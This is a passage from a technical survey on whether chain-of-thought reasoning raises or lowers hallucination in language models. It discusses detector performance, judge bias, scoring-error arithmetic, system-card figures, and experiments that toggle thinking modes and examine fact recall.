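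Reasoning by the model that writes the answer has a less favorable effect on detection. Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, tested whether chain of thought makes the remaining errors harder to find. Their detectors use signals from the model itself and do not look anything up:

- Some measure the model's internal confidence. Perplexity, for example, rises when the model gave its own words a low probability.
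- Some ask the model how certain it is or whether its statements hold up.
- Others compare repeated answers, as SelfCheckGPT does. EigenScore measures how far 15 sampled answers differ in meaning.

Cheng and colleagues applied eight detectors to four small or medium-sized models, with three reasoning prompts. Their main comparison used three question sets (TriviaQA, PopQA and HaluEval) and a set of news summaries. They labeled each answer as right or wrong in two ways, by matching its wording and by comparing its meaning with the reference. This made 768 combinations, and AUROC fell in 440 of them, or 57%. Since 50% would mean no overall tendency, the effect is uneven, and individual changes went far in both directions:

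| Model and dataset | Labels based on | Detector | Direct answer | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (8 billion), TriviaQA | Wording | SelfCheckGPT with entailment | 71.3 | 54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), PopQA | Wording | Stated certainty | 76.8 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), TriviaQA | Wording | Perplexity | 75.6 | 69.9 |
| Mistral (7 billion), HaluEval | Meaning | Perplexity | 63.4 | 75.5 |
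| Llama 3.1 (70 billion), PopQA | Meaning | EigenScore | 65.8 | 80.2 |

Stated certainty became a worse detector most often, in 42 of the 54 combinations with detailed results. EigenScore became worse in 48 of 96. When asked for Walter Matthau's first film, one model gave a wrong answer but wrote that it relied on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, and its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Repeated sampling still occasionally produced the right film, which gave the comparison-based detectors some disagreement they could detect.

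AUROC may fall because reasoning disguises errors, or because it corrects the errors that were easiest to detect. In a multiple-choice test on science questions, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from 90.5% to 97.7% while AUROC fell from 86 to 77. The few errors that remained may have been hard to detect from the start. Following the same wrong answers before and after reasoning would distinguish the two explanations.

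The labelling method also affected the results. For the distilled DeepSeek model on TriviaQA, perplexity's error-detection score fell from 54 to 51 when labels depended on wording but rose from 52 to 66 when they depended on meaning. Reasoning raised Llama's measured accuracy on HaluEval by 6 points when Cheng and colleagues matched wording and by 37 points when they compared meaning.

### Judge bias and disputed labels

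A judge model may favor answers from its own family because it shares their style or their gaps in knowledge. Gharsallah and colleagues warn that this makes grading circular. One check is to repeat the grading with a judge from another company. Qiu and colleagues used a Qwen3.5 model to compare the detectors' findings with the known errors, and five of the 14 detectors were Qwen3 models. They repeated this step with GLM-4.7, a model from another family. The average score for locating errors fell from 37 to 32, but the two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.99 across models, which suggests little favoritism. Both judges had an answer key, however, and a judge without one could favor its own family more.

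If a judge adds a fixed bonus to answers from its own model family, the bonus distorts comparisons between different companies' models but cancels out between two variants of one model. But a judge's preference for a certain style does not cancel out if reasoning changes the style of the answers. Grading by a panel, as in FACTS Grounding, reduces the effect of one judge's bias but does not remove preferences that all the judges share.

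People also disagree about some labels, so no scorer can match them all. Bao and colleagues therefore added two labels to the usual pair. A "benign" hallucination lacks support in the passage but is true or reasonable, and a "questionable" one is one that people may classify differently. Agreement among annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.75 for clearly consistent and clearly unwanted content, but 0.58 when questionable cases formed a third category. In the first round, before annotators discussed their differences, agreement was sometimes as low as 0.

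Counting these cases differently changes the rankings. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's hallucination rate was 49% counting only unwanted content, 62% counting questionable cases as well, and 84% counting benign ones too. Its rank among the ten models fell from fourth to fifth and then to joint seventh. Similarly, a variant that adds correct background knowledge could look worse under one counting rule and no different under another.

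### How scoring errors blur a small difference

Suppose 80% of a model's claims are correct when it answers directly and 84% when it reasons first. A scorer gives the wrong verdict on 10% of claims, whether they are true or false. It therefore passes 90% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones:

direct: 0.90 × 80% + 0.10 × 20% = 74.0%

reasoning: 0.90 × 84% + 0.10 × 16% = 77.2%

The scorer's errors shrink the measured gap between the variants from 4 points to 3.2. With 1,000 independent claims per variant, the standard error of the measured gap is about 1.9 points, so the gap is 1.7 standard errors, below the usual significance threshold of 1.96. With a perfect scorer, the gap would be 2.3 standard errors for the same number of claims. Claims from one answer are rarely independent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

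More claims would solve that problem, but not the one that arises if the scorer's error rate depends on the variant. Suppose reasoning leads to more complicated claims, and the scorer wrongly rejects 14% of the true ones instead of 10%. The result for reasoning becomes

0.86 × 84% + 0.10 × 16% = 73.8%

and the better variant now scores slightly lower. Researchers can correct for this by labeling a sample of claims from each variant by hand. The sample gives the share of true claims that the scorer passes (a) and the share of false claims that it passes (b), and then

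corrected precision = (measured precision − b) / (a − b)

For the reasoning variant, (73.8% − 10%) / (0.86 − 0.10) recovers the true 84%. A single error rate from a public benchmark cannot replace these samples, because it does not show whether the scorer errs at the same rates on both variants.

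## Comparisons of released reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts

One way to test whether reasoning affects factual consistency is to compare a released reasoning model with a non-reasoning model from the same developer. The question drew press coverage in April 2025, when OpenAI (2025) released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. In their system card, a report on safety tests that accompanies a new model, both had higher hallucination rates than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people.

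### PersonQA

| Test | Model | Right | Hallucination rate | Not answered | Wrong / attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | ~37% | ~25% |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59% | 33% | ~8% | ~36% |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | ~16% | ~57% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | ~9% | ~48% |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49% | 51% | ~0% | ~51% |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | ~1% | ~80% |

The last two columns are estimates that assume OpenAI divided the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions, though OpenAI does not specify this in the card. The SimpleQA results fit this assumption, because o1's two published figures add up to 91%, and the remaining 9% is almost exactly the share of questions that o1-preview left unanswered in 2024.

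OpenAI expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models have less world knowledge. It attributed o3's result to the model making more claims overall, and therefore more accurate and more inaccurate ones, but said the cause needed more research. On the estimates above, o3 answered 29 more PersonQA questions per 100 than o1, with 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. It was also wrong in a larger share of its attempts, though this may only be because o1 declined the questions that were hardest for it. o1 scores higher, by 31 to 26, if wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, as in AA-Omniscience, but o3 scores higher, by 59 to 47, if only right answers count.

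Willison (2025) noted that PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test and that the company did not appear to have shared further details. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the questions or the grading.

All three models in the card reason before they answer, so the card does not compare reasoning models with non-reasoning ones. The news article *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* (2025) adds PersonQA hallucination rates for two non-reasoning models from an earlier system card, 19% for GPT-4.5 and 30% for GPT-4o. Both rates fall between those of o1 (16%) and o3 (33%), so reasoning models had the lowest rate of the five and the two highest.

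### Later OpenAI models

OpenAI's next generation included both kinds of model. OpenAI describes gpt-5-main as the successor to GPT-4o, and gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3. A chart titled *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* compares all four on requests from ChatGPT users:

| Model | Type | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response |
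|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Ordinary | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |
| o3 | Reasoning | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| gpt-5-main | Ordinary | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| gpt-5-thinking | Reasoning | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |

The reasoning model and the ordinary model made errors at almost the same rate in the older generation, but in the newer one the reasoning model's share of incorrect claims was less than half the ordinary model's. The newer reasoning model also made more correct claims per response, so its lower error rate did not come from writing less. All four models could browse the web, so better use of search may explain some of the difference.

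OpenAI's system cards from July to September 2026 do not use PersonQA in their hallucination sections. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) instead uses conversations that ChatGPT users had flagged as containing factual errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model in its family, made slightly fewer errors in these conversations than GPT-5.5 and repeated the flagged errors significantly less often. OpenAI also had the new model rewrite the last reply in past ChatGPT conversations, and an automatic judge found 10% fewer cases of concealed uncertainty than with GPT-5.5.

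OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports results for an August version of the model on three sets of prompts: typical requests that depend heavily on facts, flagged conversations, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access counted the incorrect claims and the responses that contained at least one. GPT-5.6 Sol's error rates were roughly 60% lower than those of GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna reduced errors by over 60% on the medical, legal and financial questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI ran the system card's safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings. If that includes these hallucination tests, longer reasoning probably does not explain much of the improvement.

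OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports results on the flagged conversations. Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol, and the improvement was largest at very low reasoning settings. This too suggests that changes in training, and not only more reasoning, made the newer model more factual.

Testing on flagged conversations can favor a new model. If many of the conversations came from the older model in the comparison, they were selected because that model failed on them, while for the new model they are ordinary difficult questions. OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in normal use. The cards also compare each model with its predecessor, so none of these tests isolates the effect of reasoning.

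### Accuracy by training method

Different training methods may explain why some reasoning models do better than ordinary ones and others do worse. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, sorted released reasoning models into three groups:

- **Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning.** The developer first trains the model on examples of long reasoning, a step often called a cold start. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards follows.
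- **Reinforcement learning only.** The developer skips the examples, and the model develops its own way of reasoning from the rewards.
- **Fine-tuning only.** The model learns to imitate reasoning traces, usually from a stronger model. This is called distillation.

Yao and colleagues gave each model and a non-reasoning counterpart the SimpleQA questions and 17,944 questions from TriviaQA, without documents. Qwen3-32B judged the answers, since exact matching would reject some correct ones. For example, one reference answer is "Abode of Peace", another name for Brunei. The figures show accuracy in percent for the counterpart and then for the reasoning model:

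| Training | Counterpart and reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stages | DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| Both stages | Qwen3-32B, thinking off and on | 5.8 → 6.7 | 61.1 → 65.1 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-9B, GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| Both stages | GLM-4-32B-Base, GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-Base, MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
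| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-7B, DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | Qwen2.5-32B, DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-14B, R1 distilled | 5.1 → 5.2 | 64.3 → 58.6 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen2.5-32B, R1 distilled | 9.7 → 7.4 | 64.1 → 63.0 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.1 8B, R1 distilled | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Llama 3.3 70B, R1 distilled | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |
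| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B-Base, Qwen3-14B | 7.8 → 5.2 | 60.6 → 62.3 |

All eight scores rose for the models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, though most of the gains are small. Five of six scores fell after reinforcement learning alone, and seven of ten fell after fine-tuning alone. For GLM-4-32B, which had both stages, the gain on SimpleQA is about one standard error if the two sets of answers are independent. The gains on TriviaQA are harder to attribute to chance because that test has four times as many questions.

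The pattern does not prove that combining the stages protects factuality. The models with both stages include their developers' flagship products, which may also have benefited from better data or other training. In contrast, developers often use reinforcement learning alone to make intermediate models that produce data for later training. Yao and colleagues trained no models themselves, and they acknowledge that a stricter test would control the data, the number of training steps and the settings.

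Accuracy counts abstentions and missing answers as failures, so it can fall without hallucination rising, although Yao and colleagues describe falls in accuracy as increases in hallucination.

### Flaw repetition and think-answer mismatch

Yao and colleagues used Qwen3-32B to check the incorrect outputs for two kinds of failure. In flaw repetition, the model repeats the same faulty idea in slightly different words and may reach its output limit before it answers. When asked what Daemon Targaryen says about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero repeated a false quotation until it reached the limit without answering.

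In think-answer mismatch, the final answer differs from the conclusion of the reasoning. For example, when asked who founded the jazz band Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model concluded in its reasoning that it was Freddie Keppard, but answered Fred Hager. The paper lists Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.

These are the shares of incorrect outputs with each failure:

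| Model | Training | Flaw repetition, SimpleQA | Flaw repetition, TriviaQA | Mismatch, SimpleQA | Mismatch, TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | Both stages | 5.6% | 5.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| DeepMath-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 17.8% | 14.7% | 4.6% | 4.3% |
| R1 distilled into Qwen | Fine-tuning only | 9.7% | 17.9% | 1.0% | 1.7% |

Together, the two failures are too rare to explain the whole loss of accuracy. DeepMath-Zero got 65.6% of TriviaQA questions wrong, and at most 19% of those outputs had either failure, which is about 12.5% of all questions. Its accuracy was 20.1 points below that of Qwen2.5-7B. Even if it would otherwise have answered all of the affected questions correctly, more than a third of the loss would remain. An endless loop also differs from a false answer because it gives the user no claim to believe.

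Yao and colleagues also tested whether agreement among a model's answers matched its accuracy. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times and used the share of answers that matched the most common one as the model's confidence. A well-calibrated model would be right on about 70% of the questions for which seven of its ten answers agreed. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was smaller for GLM-4-Z1-32B than for its non-reasoning counterpart (0.120 compared with 0.146), but larger for DeepMath-Zero (0.156 compared with 0.114) and Qwen3-14B (0.183 compared with 0.110). Agreement among answers is therefore a less reliable guide to accuracy for the last two models than for their counterparts.

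In another test, Yao and colleagues used a small classifier to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct. They conclude that some training methods destroy information about uncertainty. The evidence is weak, because nine of the ten reported classifier accuracies are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores. A classifier for a yes-or-no question should also do better than the 15.5% listed for MiMo-7B-RL-Zero, since always predicting "wrong" would be right 84.5% of the time.

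Training might also overwrite stored facts. Among the four models compared, however, larger changes to the weights did not consistently accompany larger losses of accuracy. GLM-4-Z1-32B's accuracy rose even though its weights differed most from its counterpart's, while DeepMath-Zero, whose weights changed least, lost 20 points of accuracy on TriviaQA.

### DeepSeek-R1 on short and long answers

R1 did better than V3 on both short-answer tests, but Chen and colleagues found the reverse on long answers. They compared V3 with R1, and Qwen2.5-32B with the reasoning model QwQ-32B, on six datasets. These are the averages, with the total number of claims estimated from the precision and detail level for each dataset:

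| Model | Factual precision | Supported claims per answer | All claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.0% | 30.7 | ~55 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.7% | 27.0 | ~59 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 51.4% | 21.9 | ~42 |
| QwQ-32B | 38.3% | 27.3 | ~70 |

The reasoning model had lower precision in all 12 comparisons, so the average does not depend on one unusual dataset. R1's precision was 7.5 points lower than V3's on the hard part of FACTORY and 12.8 points lower on the hard part of FactBench.

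Longer answers explain part of the gap between the Qwen models. QwQ made about 28 more claims per answer than its non-reasoning counterpart, of which only about five were supported. Answer length does not explain R1's result, because R1 made only slightly more claims than V3, and fewer of them were supported.

Abstention could reconcile some of the results, because a model that guesses more can raise its SimpleQA accuracy while lowering its factual precision. For example, if V3 attempted 500 of 1,000 SimpleQA questions and R1 attempted 800, the accuracies that Yao and colleagues report would mean that 48% of V3's attempts were right but only 36% of R1's. They do not report how many questions each model attempted, so this remains a possibility. However, R1's long answers contain fewer supported claims than V3's. If R1 were simply more willing to make claims, they should contain more, as QwQ's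 did compared with Qwen2.5's.

The tasks also differ, because the model can use its whole reasoning trace to find the one fact a short question requires, while a long answer contains about 60 claims, most of which may never come up in the trace. Yao and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps because the model writes out relevant knowledge before it answers. That could help with one obscure name without improving dozens of incidental details.

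Scoring may also contribute. If R1 adds more specific or unusual details that VeriScore's searches cannot confirm, its precision could fall even if those details are true. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the results, because human verification costs an estimated $4 per answer. Checking 100 answers from each DeepSeek model would cost $800 and would show whether VeriScore is equally accurate for both.

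GPT-4o, prompted to judge general helpfulness, rated R1's answers above V3's in 55.0% of comparisons and QwQ's above Qwen2.5's in 68.0%. The reasoning models' answers were therefore rated better more often, even though they contained a larger share of unsupported claims.

### Twelve models on older benchmarks

Short answers do not always favor R1. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six pairs of models. They included V3 with R1, Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ, and four smaller models with versions trained on R1's reasoning. They used three tests:

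- For TruthfulQA, each model wrote an answer and a fine-tuned version of GPT-3 judged whether it was truthful.
- HalluQA is a similar test in Chinese, with GPT-4 as the judge.
- For HaluEval, the model saw a question with two candidate answers and had to identify the correct one.

The reasoning models had higher hallucination rates on TruthfulQA, HalluQA and HaluEval. This agrees with the average results of Yao and colleagues for the distilled 14-billion-parameter Qwen model and the distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but not for R1. TruthfulQA and HalluQA contain many questions designed to elicit popular misconceptions, while SimpleQA asks for obscure facts. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize a correct answer rather than produce one.

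Li and Ng then examined 200 HaluEval questions that V3 had answered correctly and R1 had not. Most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. But the sample leaves out questions that R1 answered correctly and V3 did not, so it does not show whether reasoning causes more errors than it prevents.

They argue that the errors come from rewarding only the final answer. Suppose a model has probability p of answering correctly and receives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. In their simplified analysis, the training signal is zero after every wrong answer, and its standard deviation relative to its average is

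√((1 − p) / p)

This ratio is 1 when p is 50% and about 10 when p is 1%, so training on hard questions is unstable. Li and Ng add that the model has to keep varying its answers to find right ones, and that this variation increases the risk of false statements. A model that always gives the same wrong answer never receives a signal to change.

This argument does not explain all of their results. Four of their six reasoning models were trained to imitate R1's traces, without reinforcement learning of their own, and also did worse. They may have inherited R1's tendencies, or fine-tuning on long reasoning may itself reduce factuality, as the results of Yao and colleagues suggest.

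### Summaries of documents

Unlike questions answered from memory, the summaries on Vectara's leaderboard test grounding. Chen and colleagues cite the leaderboard as suggesting that reasoning models hallucinate more than non-reasoning ones.

Yet OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini had a lower hallucination rate than two of the company's non-reasoning models on a Hugging Face summarization leaderboard, which appears to be Vectara's. *OpenAIs o3 and o4-mini hallucinate way higher than previous models* reported in April 2025 that the rate was 0.8% for o3-mini at high effort, 1.2% for GPT-4.5 and 1.5% for GPT-4o. With about 1,000 documents, the difference between o3-mini and GPT-4o is about seven summaries, or roughly 1.5 standard errors if the errors are independent, which is too small to rule out chance. The detector adds further uncertainty, since Vectara's HHEM-2.1 did little better than chance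 on the difficult summaries in FaithBench.

### Other differences between paired models

A gap between two released models may also come from their training data, the length of their answers or how readily they decline to answer. Two reasoning models can differ as much as a reasoning model and an ordinary one. Kalai and colleagues report these results on SimpleQA:

| Reasoning model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
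|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

Gpt-5-thinking-mini gave slightly fewer right answers than o4-mini but only about a third as many wrong ones, mainly because it declined half the questions. Reasoning could therefore look harmful if a non-reasoning model is compared with o4-mini, but helpful if it is compared with gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The choice of counterpart also affects the comparison. Yao and colleagues compared R1 with the finished V3 model because they could not readily run the version from which R1's training started. For GLM-4-Z1-9B, they used a model already trained to follow instructions because the developer had not released the base model. The other counterparts were base models, which had learned only to predict text and needed three worked examples in the prompt to answer in the right format. The reasoning models received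 the same examples, but this does not remove the effects of learning to follow instructions.

Qwen3-32B is the only one of their pairs in which both sets of answers came from the same weights. Turning thinking on raised its accuracy by 4.0 points on TriviaQA and by 0.9 points on SimpleQA. Differences in training cannot explain those gains, although thinking may have changed how often the model declined to answer.

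## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off in one model

Switching reasoning on and off in one model keeps the weights the same, which avoids the differences in size, data and training that complicate comparisons between released models. Researchers can also compare the answers question by question to see whether a small average gain comes from a few improvements or from many changes in both directions.

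The switch can still change more than the reasoning. Developers recommend different sampling settings for the two modes, and a model may have seen more training examples in one mode than in the other. Turning thinking off also doesn't always stop a model from reasoning in its answer. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models on yes-or-no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. With thinking off, on average about 5% of yes-or-no answers, 46% of multiple-choice answers and nearly 100% of open-ended answers contained visible reasoning.

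The open-ended questions were all mathematics problems, so the last figure probably doesn't apply to trivia. On a multiple-choice exam with thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave the answer with no other text for 95.5% of humanities questions but for only 36.4% of science and mathematics questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash almost always added other text in both groups. When a "direct" answer contains some reasoning, the experiment compares short reasoning with long reasoning and may understate the effect of thinking.

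### Flips in both directions

Wang, Zheng and colleagues counted flips, which are questions whose answer changes from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, between two reasoning variants. They tested five sizes of Qwen3 on TriviaQA. Turning thinking on raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 52.2% to 56.4%, a net gain of 4.2 points. That gain hides changes on 19% of the questions:

| Qwen3 size | Right in both modes | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Wrong in both modes | Net gain (points) |
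|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 19.32% | 12.32% | 5.38% | 62.98% | 6.9 |
| 4 billion | 33.96% | 12.15% | 5.83% | 48.06% | 6.3 |
| 8 billion | 44.68% | 11.74% | 7.50% | 36.08% | 4.2 |
| 14 billion | 52.36% | 10.45% | 6.75% | 30.43% | 3.7 |
| 32 billion | 54.92% | 10.22% | 6.27% | 28.60% | 4.0 |

Thinking corrected about a quarter of the 8-billion-parameter model's wrong answers but made 14% of its right answers wrong. For example, when asked which country administers Christmas Island, a model correctly answered Australia with thinking off, but with thinking on it confused the island with British territories and answered the United Kingdom.

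How far flips to right outnumber flips to wrong depends on the dataset. On NQ-Open, which consists of questions that people typed into Google, 9.4% of Qwen3-8B's answers flipped to right and 8.1% to wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, 6.0% flipped to right and 0.9% to wrong. A mathematics problem contains the information needed to solve it, so a model can check each step against the question, whereas a trivia question offers little to check against.

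Wang, Zheng and colleagues call every flip from right to wrong a "thinking-induced hallucination", which is too broad. They grade abstentions as wrong, so some of these flips may be refusals to answer. Others may be chance, because the software samples each answer at random. Suppose that on 30% of the questions a model has a 50% chance of answering correctly in either mode, and that on the rest it always gives the same result. Thinking then has no effect, yet 7.5% of all questions will flip to wrong and another 7.5% to right. Chance flips tend to cancel out, so they inflate the 19% but do not explain the net gain.

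Running the model twice in the same mode would show how many flips are due to chance. Work by Wang, Zheng and colleagues provides some evidence that many are not. To choose questions for a training method that discourages harmful flips, they drew six answers per mode to each of 76,523 TriviaQA questions. For Qwen3-4B, they kept a question if all six answers were right with thinking on and none with it off, or if at least five more answers were right with thinking off than with it on. These rules selected 5,660 questions. If every answer had a 50% chance of being right in both modes, the rules would select only about 260. Thinking therefore has a repeatable effect on thousands of questions, though the 5,660 include both questions it helped and questions it harmed.

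### Stored facts that a model cannot recall

A wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but cannot retrieve it from the question. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built the WikiProfile benchmark to separate these cases. It has ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They asked 13 models every question eight times with thinking on and eight times with it off. Models without a thinking mode received a chain-of-thought prompt instead.

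One fact in their paper is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played at the Boardwalk. The grade for a question is

g = right answers / (right answers + wrong answers)

which leaves out abstentions and partly correct answers. Two definitions follow from it:

- **Encoded.** The model has g above 0.5 on at least one of two tasks that supply the Wikipedia text leading up to the fact. One task asks the model to continue the text, and the other asks a question about the fact. Thinking is always off, so that the model cannot work out the answer.
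- **Known.** The model has g above 0.5 on all four questions that come without the text. Two are direct and two are reverse, each pair in two wordings.

Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% with thinking off and 11% to 12% with thinking on. Among models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that were encoded but not known directly, and at most 20% of those that were not encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models recall facts they have already encoded.

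The definitions widen the gap between storage and recall, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes one of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly. A model with a 93% chance of passing each question independently would know only 75% of the facts. The recovery rate may also be too high. Some facts that narrowly miss the threshold would pass on a second run with thinking still off, and encoded facts are probably closer to the threshold than the others. Such chance variation cannot explain why the share of all facts that the models failed to recall fell by more than half.

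Calderon and colleagues ran 104 statistical tests on WikiProfile, comparing the overall distribution of grades between wordings close to the Wikipedia text and more natural ones. They found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. This is compatible with the disagreement that Elazar and colleagues found between phrasings, because two wordings can have the same distribution of grades even if the model fails on different facts under each.

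With thinking off, GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts from direct questions but only 74% from reverse ones. On multiple-choice versions, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any model, which suggests that models store the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer to reverse questions.

### Filler text and recalled facts

Recalling a single fact does not require several steps of logic, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested two explanations using 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, a set built from templates such as "Who is the author of [X]?"

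Gekhman and colleagues first drew 100 answers per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on, and another 100 with it off. They then calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers is right. Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both datasets, and the gap was often wider at large k. For Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA Verified, pass@k nearly doubled at some values of k. If thinking only made likely answers more likely, the gap would shrink as k grew, because the model would eventually produce the same answers without thinking. They conclude that thinking helps models recall facts that they can hardly ever recall without it.

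Varied guessing could also raise pass@k, since a model that tries many different years will sometimes guess the right one. Calderon and colleagues' WikiProfile results are evidence against this as the main explanation. Thinking helped models trained to think answer the same question correctly more consistently, which more varied guessing would not do.

The first proposed explanation is extra computation. Every token in the trace gives the model another round of calculation before it answers, whatever the token says. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from there. Accuracy on a single try rose well above that of direct answers:

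| Text before the answer | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| None (thinking off) | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| The model's own trace | 27.9% | 56.9% |

The last row comes from a simulation that left out 2% to 4% of the questions, so the comparison is approximate. The comparison still suggests that, on a single try, meaningless text provides most of the benefit of thinking. Real traces had a clearer advantage in pass@k.

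The gain might instead come from a training bias toward thinking mode. Gekhman and colleagues checked this by inserting "Let me think." only once, which also puts the model in thinking mode. The long filler did better, so the additional computation helps. On SimpleQA Verified, however, performance improved only up to an input length of about 2,048 tokens and then declined.

The second explanation is that related facts act as cues. Gekhman and colleagues used another model to extract the facts from each trace, then removed any that repeated the question or revealed the answer. With thinking off, Gemini 2.5 Flash did better when given the remaining facts than when given filler of the same length, so the content of a trace matters as well as its length.

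For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal with thinking off. With thinking on, its trace listed the kings in order. When given only the other nine entries from that list, the model answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length, it named the seventh king. The remaining facts in such lists can still mention the right answer in another context. When Gekhman and colleagues removed every fact that mentioned it, the benefit of the lists shrank but did not disappear.

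### False facts in the reasoning trace

A model that recalls facts as cues may recall false ones. Gekhman and colleagues used a search-enabled version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to check each fact extracted from the reasoning traces. They called a trace clean if all its facts were correct and hallucinated if at least one was not. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of clean traces ended in a correct answer, compared with 26.4% of hallucinated ones. On EntityQuestions, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

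Difficult questions could explain the gap, because an obscure subject makes both the trace and the answer more likely to be wrong. The checker may widen the gap, since its instructions class a fact as incorrect if the search finds no evidence for it, and evidence for obscure facts is harder to find. Gekhman and colleagues checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with all of them, but a sample that small cannot rule out an error rate of 10%.

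To control for difficulty, they compared clean and hallucinated traces for the same question. They used questions with at least ten traces of each kind, and left out those where both kinds always led to right answers or always led to wrong ones. They plotted each question's accuracy after clean traces (x) against its accuracy after hallucinated traces (y) and fitted a line. The slope was 0.84 for SimpleQA Verified and 0.86 for EntityQuestions. They interpret a slope below 1 as evidence that false facts lower accuracy.

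Noise in x can produce such a slope even if false facts have no effect. The accuracy after clean traces is an estimate from a limited number of samples. A question with an unusually high estimate has probably been lucky, and its accuracy after hallucinated traces will tend to be lower. If the two true rates are equal, the expected slope of an ordinary fitted line is

variance of true rates / (variance of true rates + variance of sampling noise)

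Suppose the true rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and each question has n clean traces. The variance of the true rates is 1/12 and the average sampling variance is 1/(6n), so the expected slope is n / (n + 2):

| Clean traces per question | Expected slope with no effect of false facts |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 |
| 20 | 0.91 |
| 50 | 0.96 |

Noise alone could therefore explain slopes of 0.84 and 0.86 if most questions had only slightly more than ten clean traces. With more traces, noise would explain only part of the result unless the true rates were closer together. If the true rates ranged from 20% to 80%, for example, the expected slope would be about 0.85 even with 40 clean traces per question.

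The average difference between the two accuracies for each question would be a better test, because random noise does not bias that average. A simulation that selected traces by their facts comes close to this test. Accuracy was higher for traces with only correct facts than for all traces that contained facts, by 1.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 1.4 points on EntityQuestions. The second group includes the clean traces, so the gap between clean and hallucinated traces is probably wider, but it is still likely to be much smaller than the raw gaps of 15 and 39 points.

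Even a reliable gap would not prove that false facts cause wrong answers, because a model may reach a wrong answer first and then produce false details that support it. Inserting a false fact into an otherwise accurate trace and regenerating the answer would distinguish the two explanations.

### Longer thinking and a prompt cue

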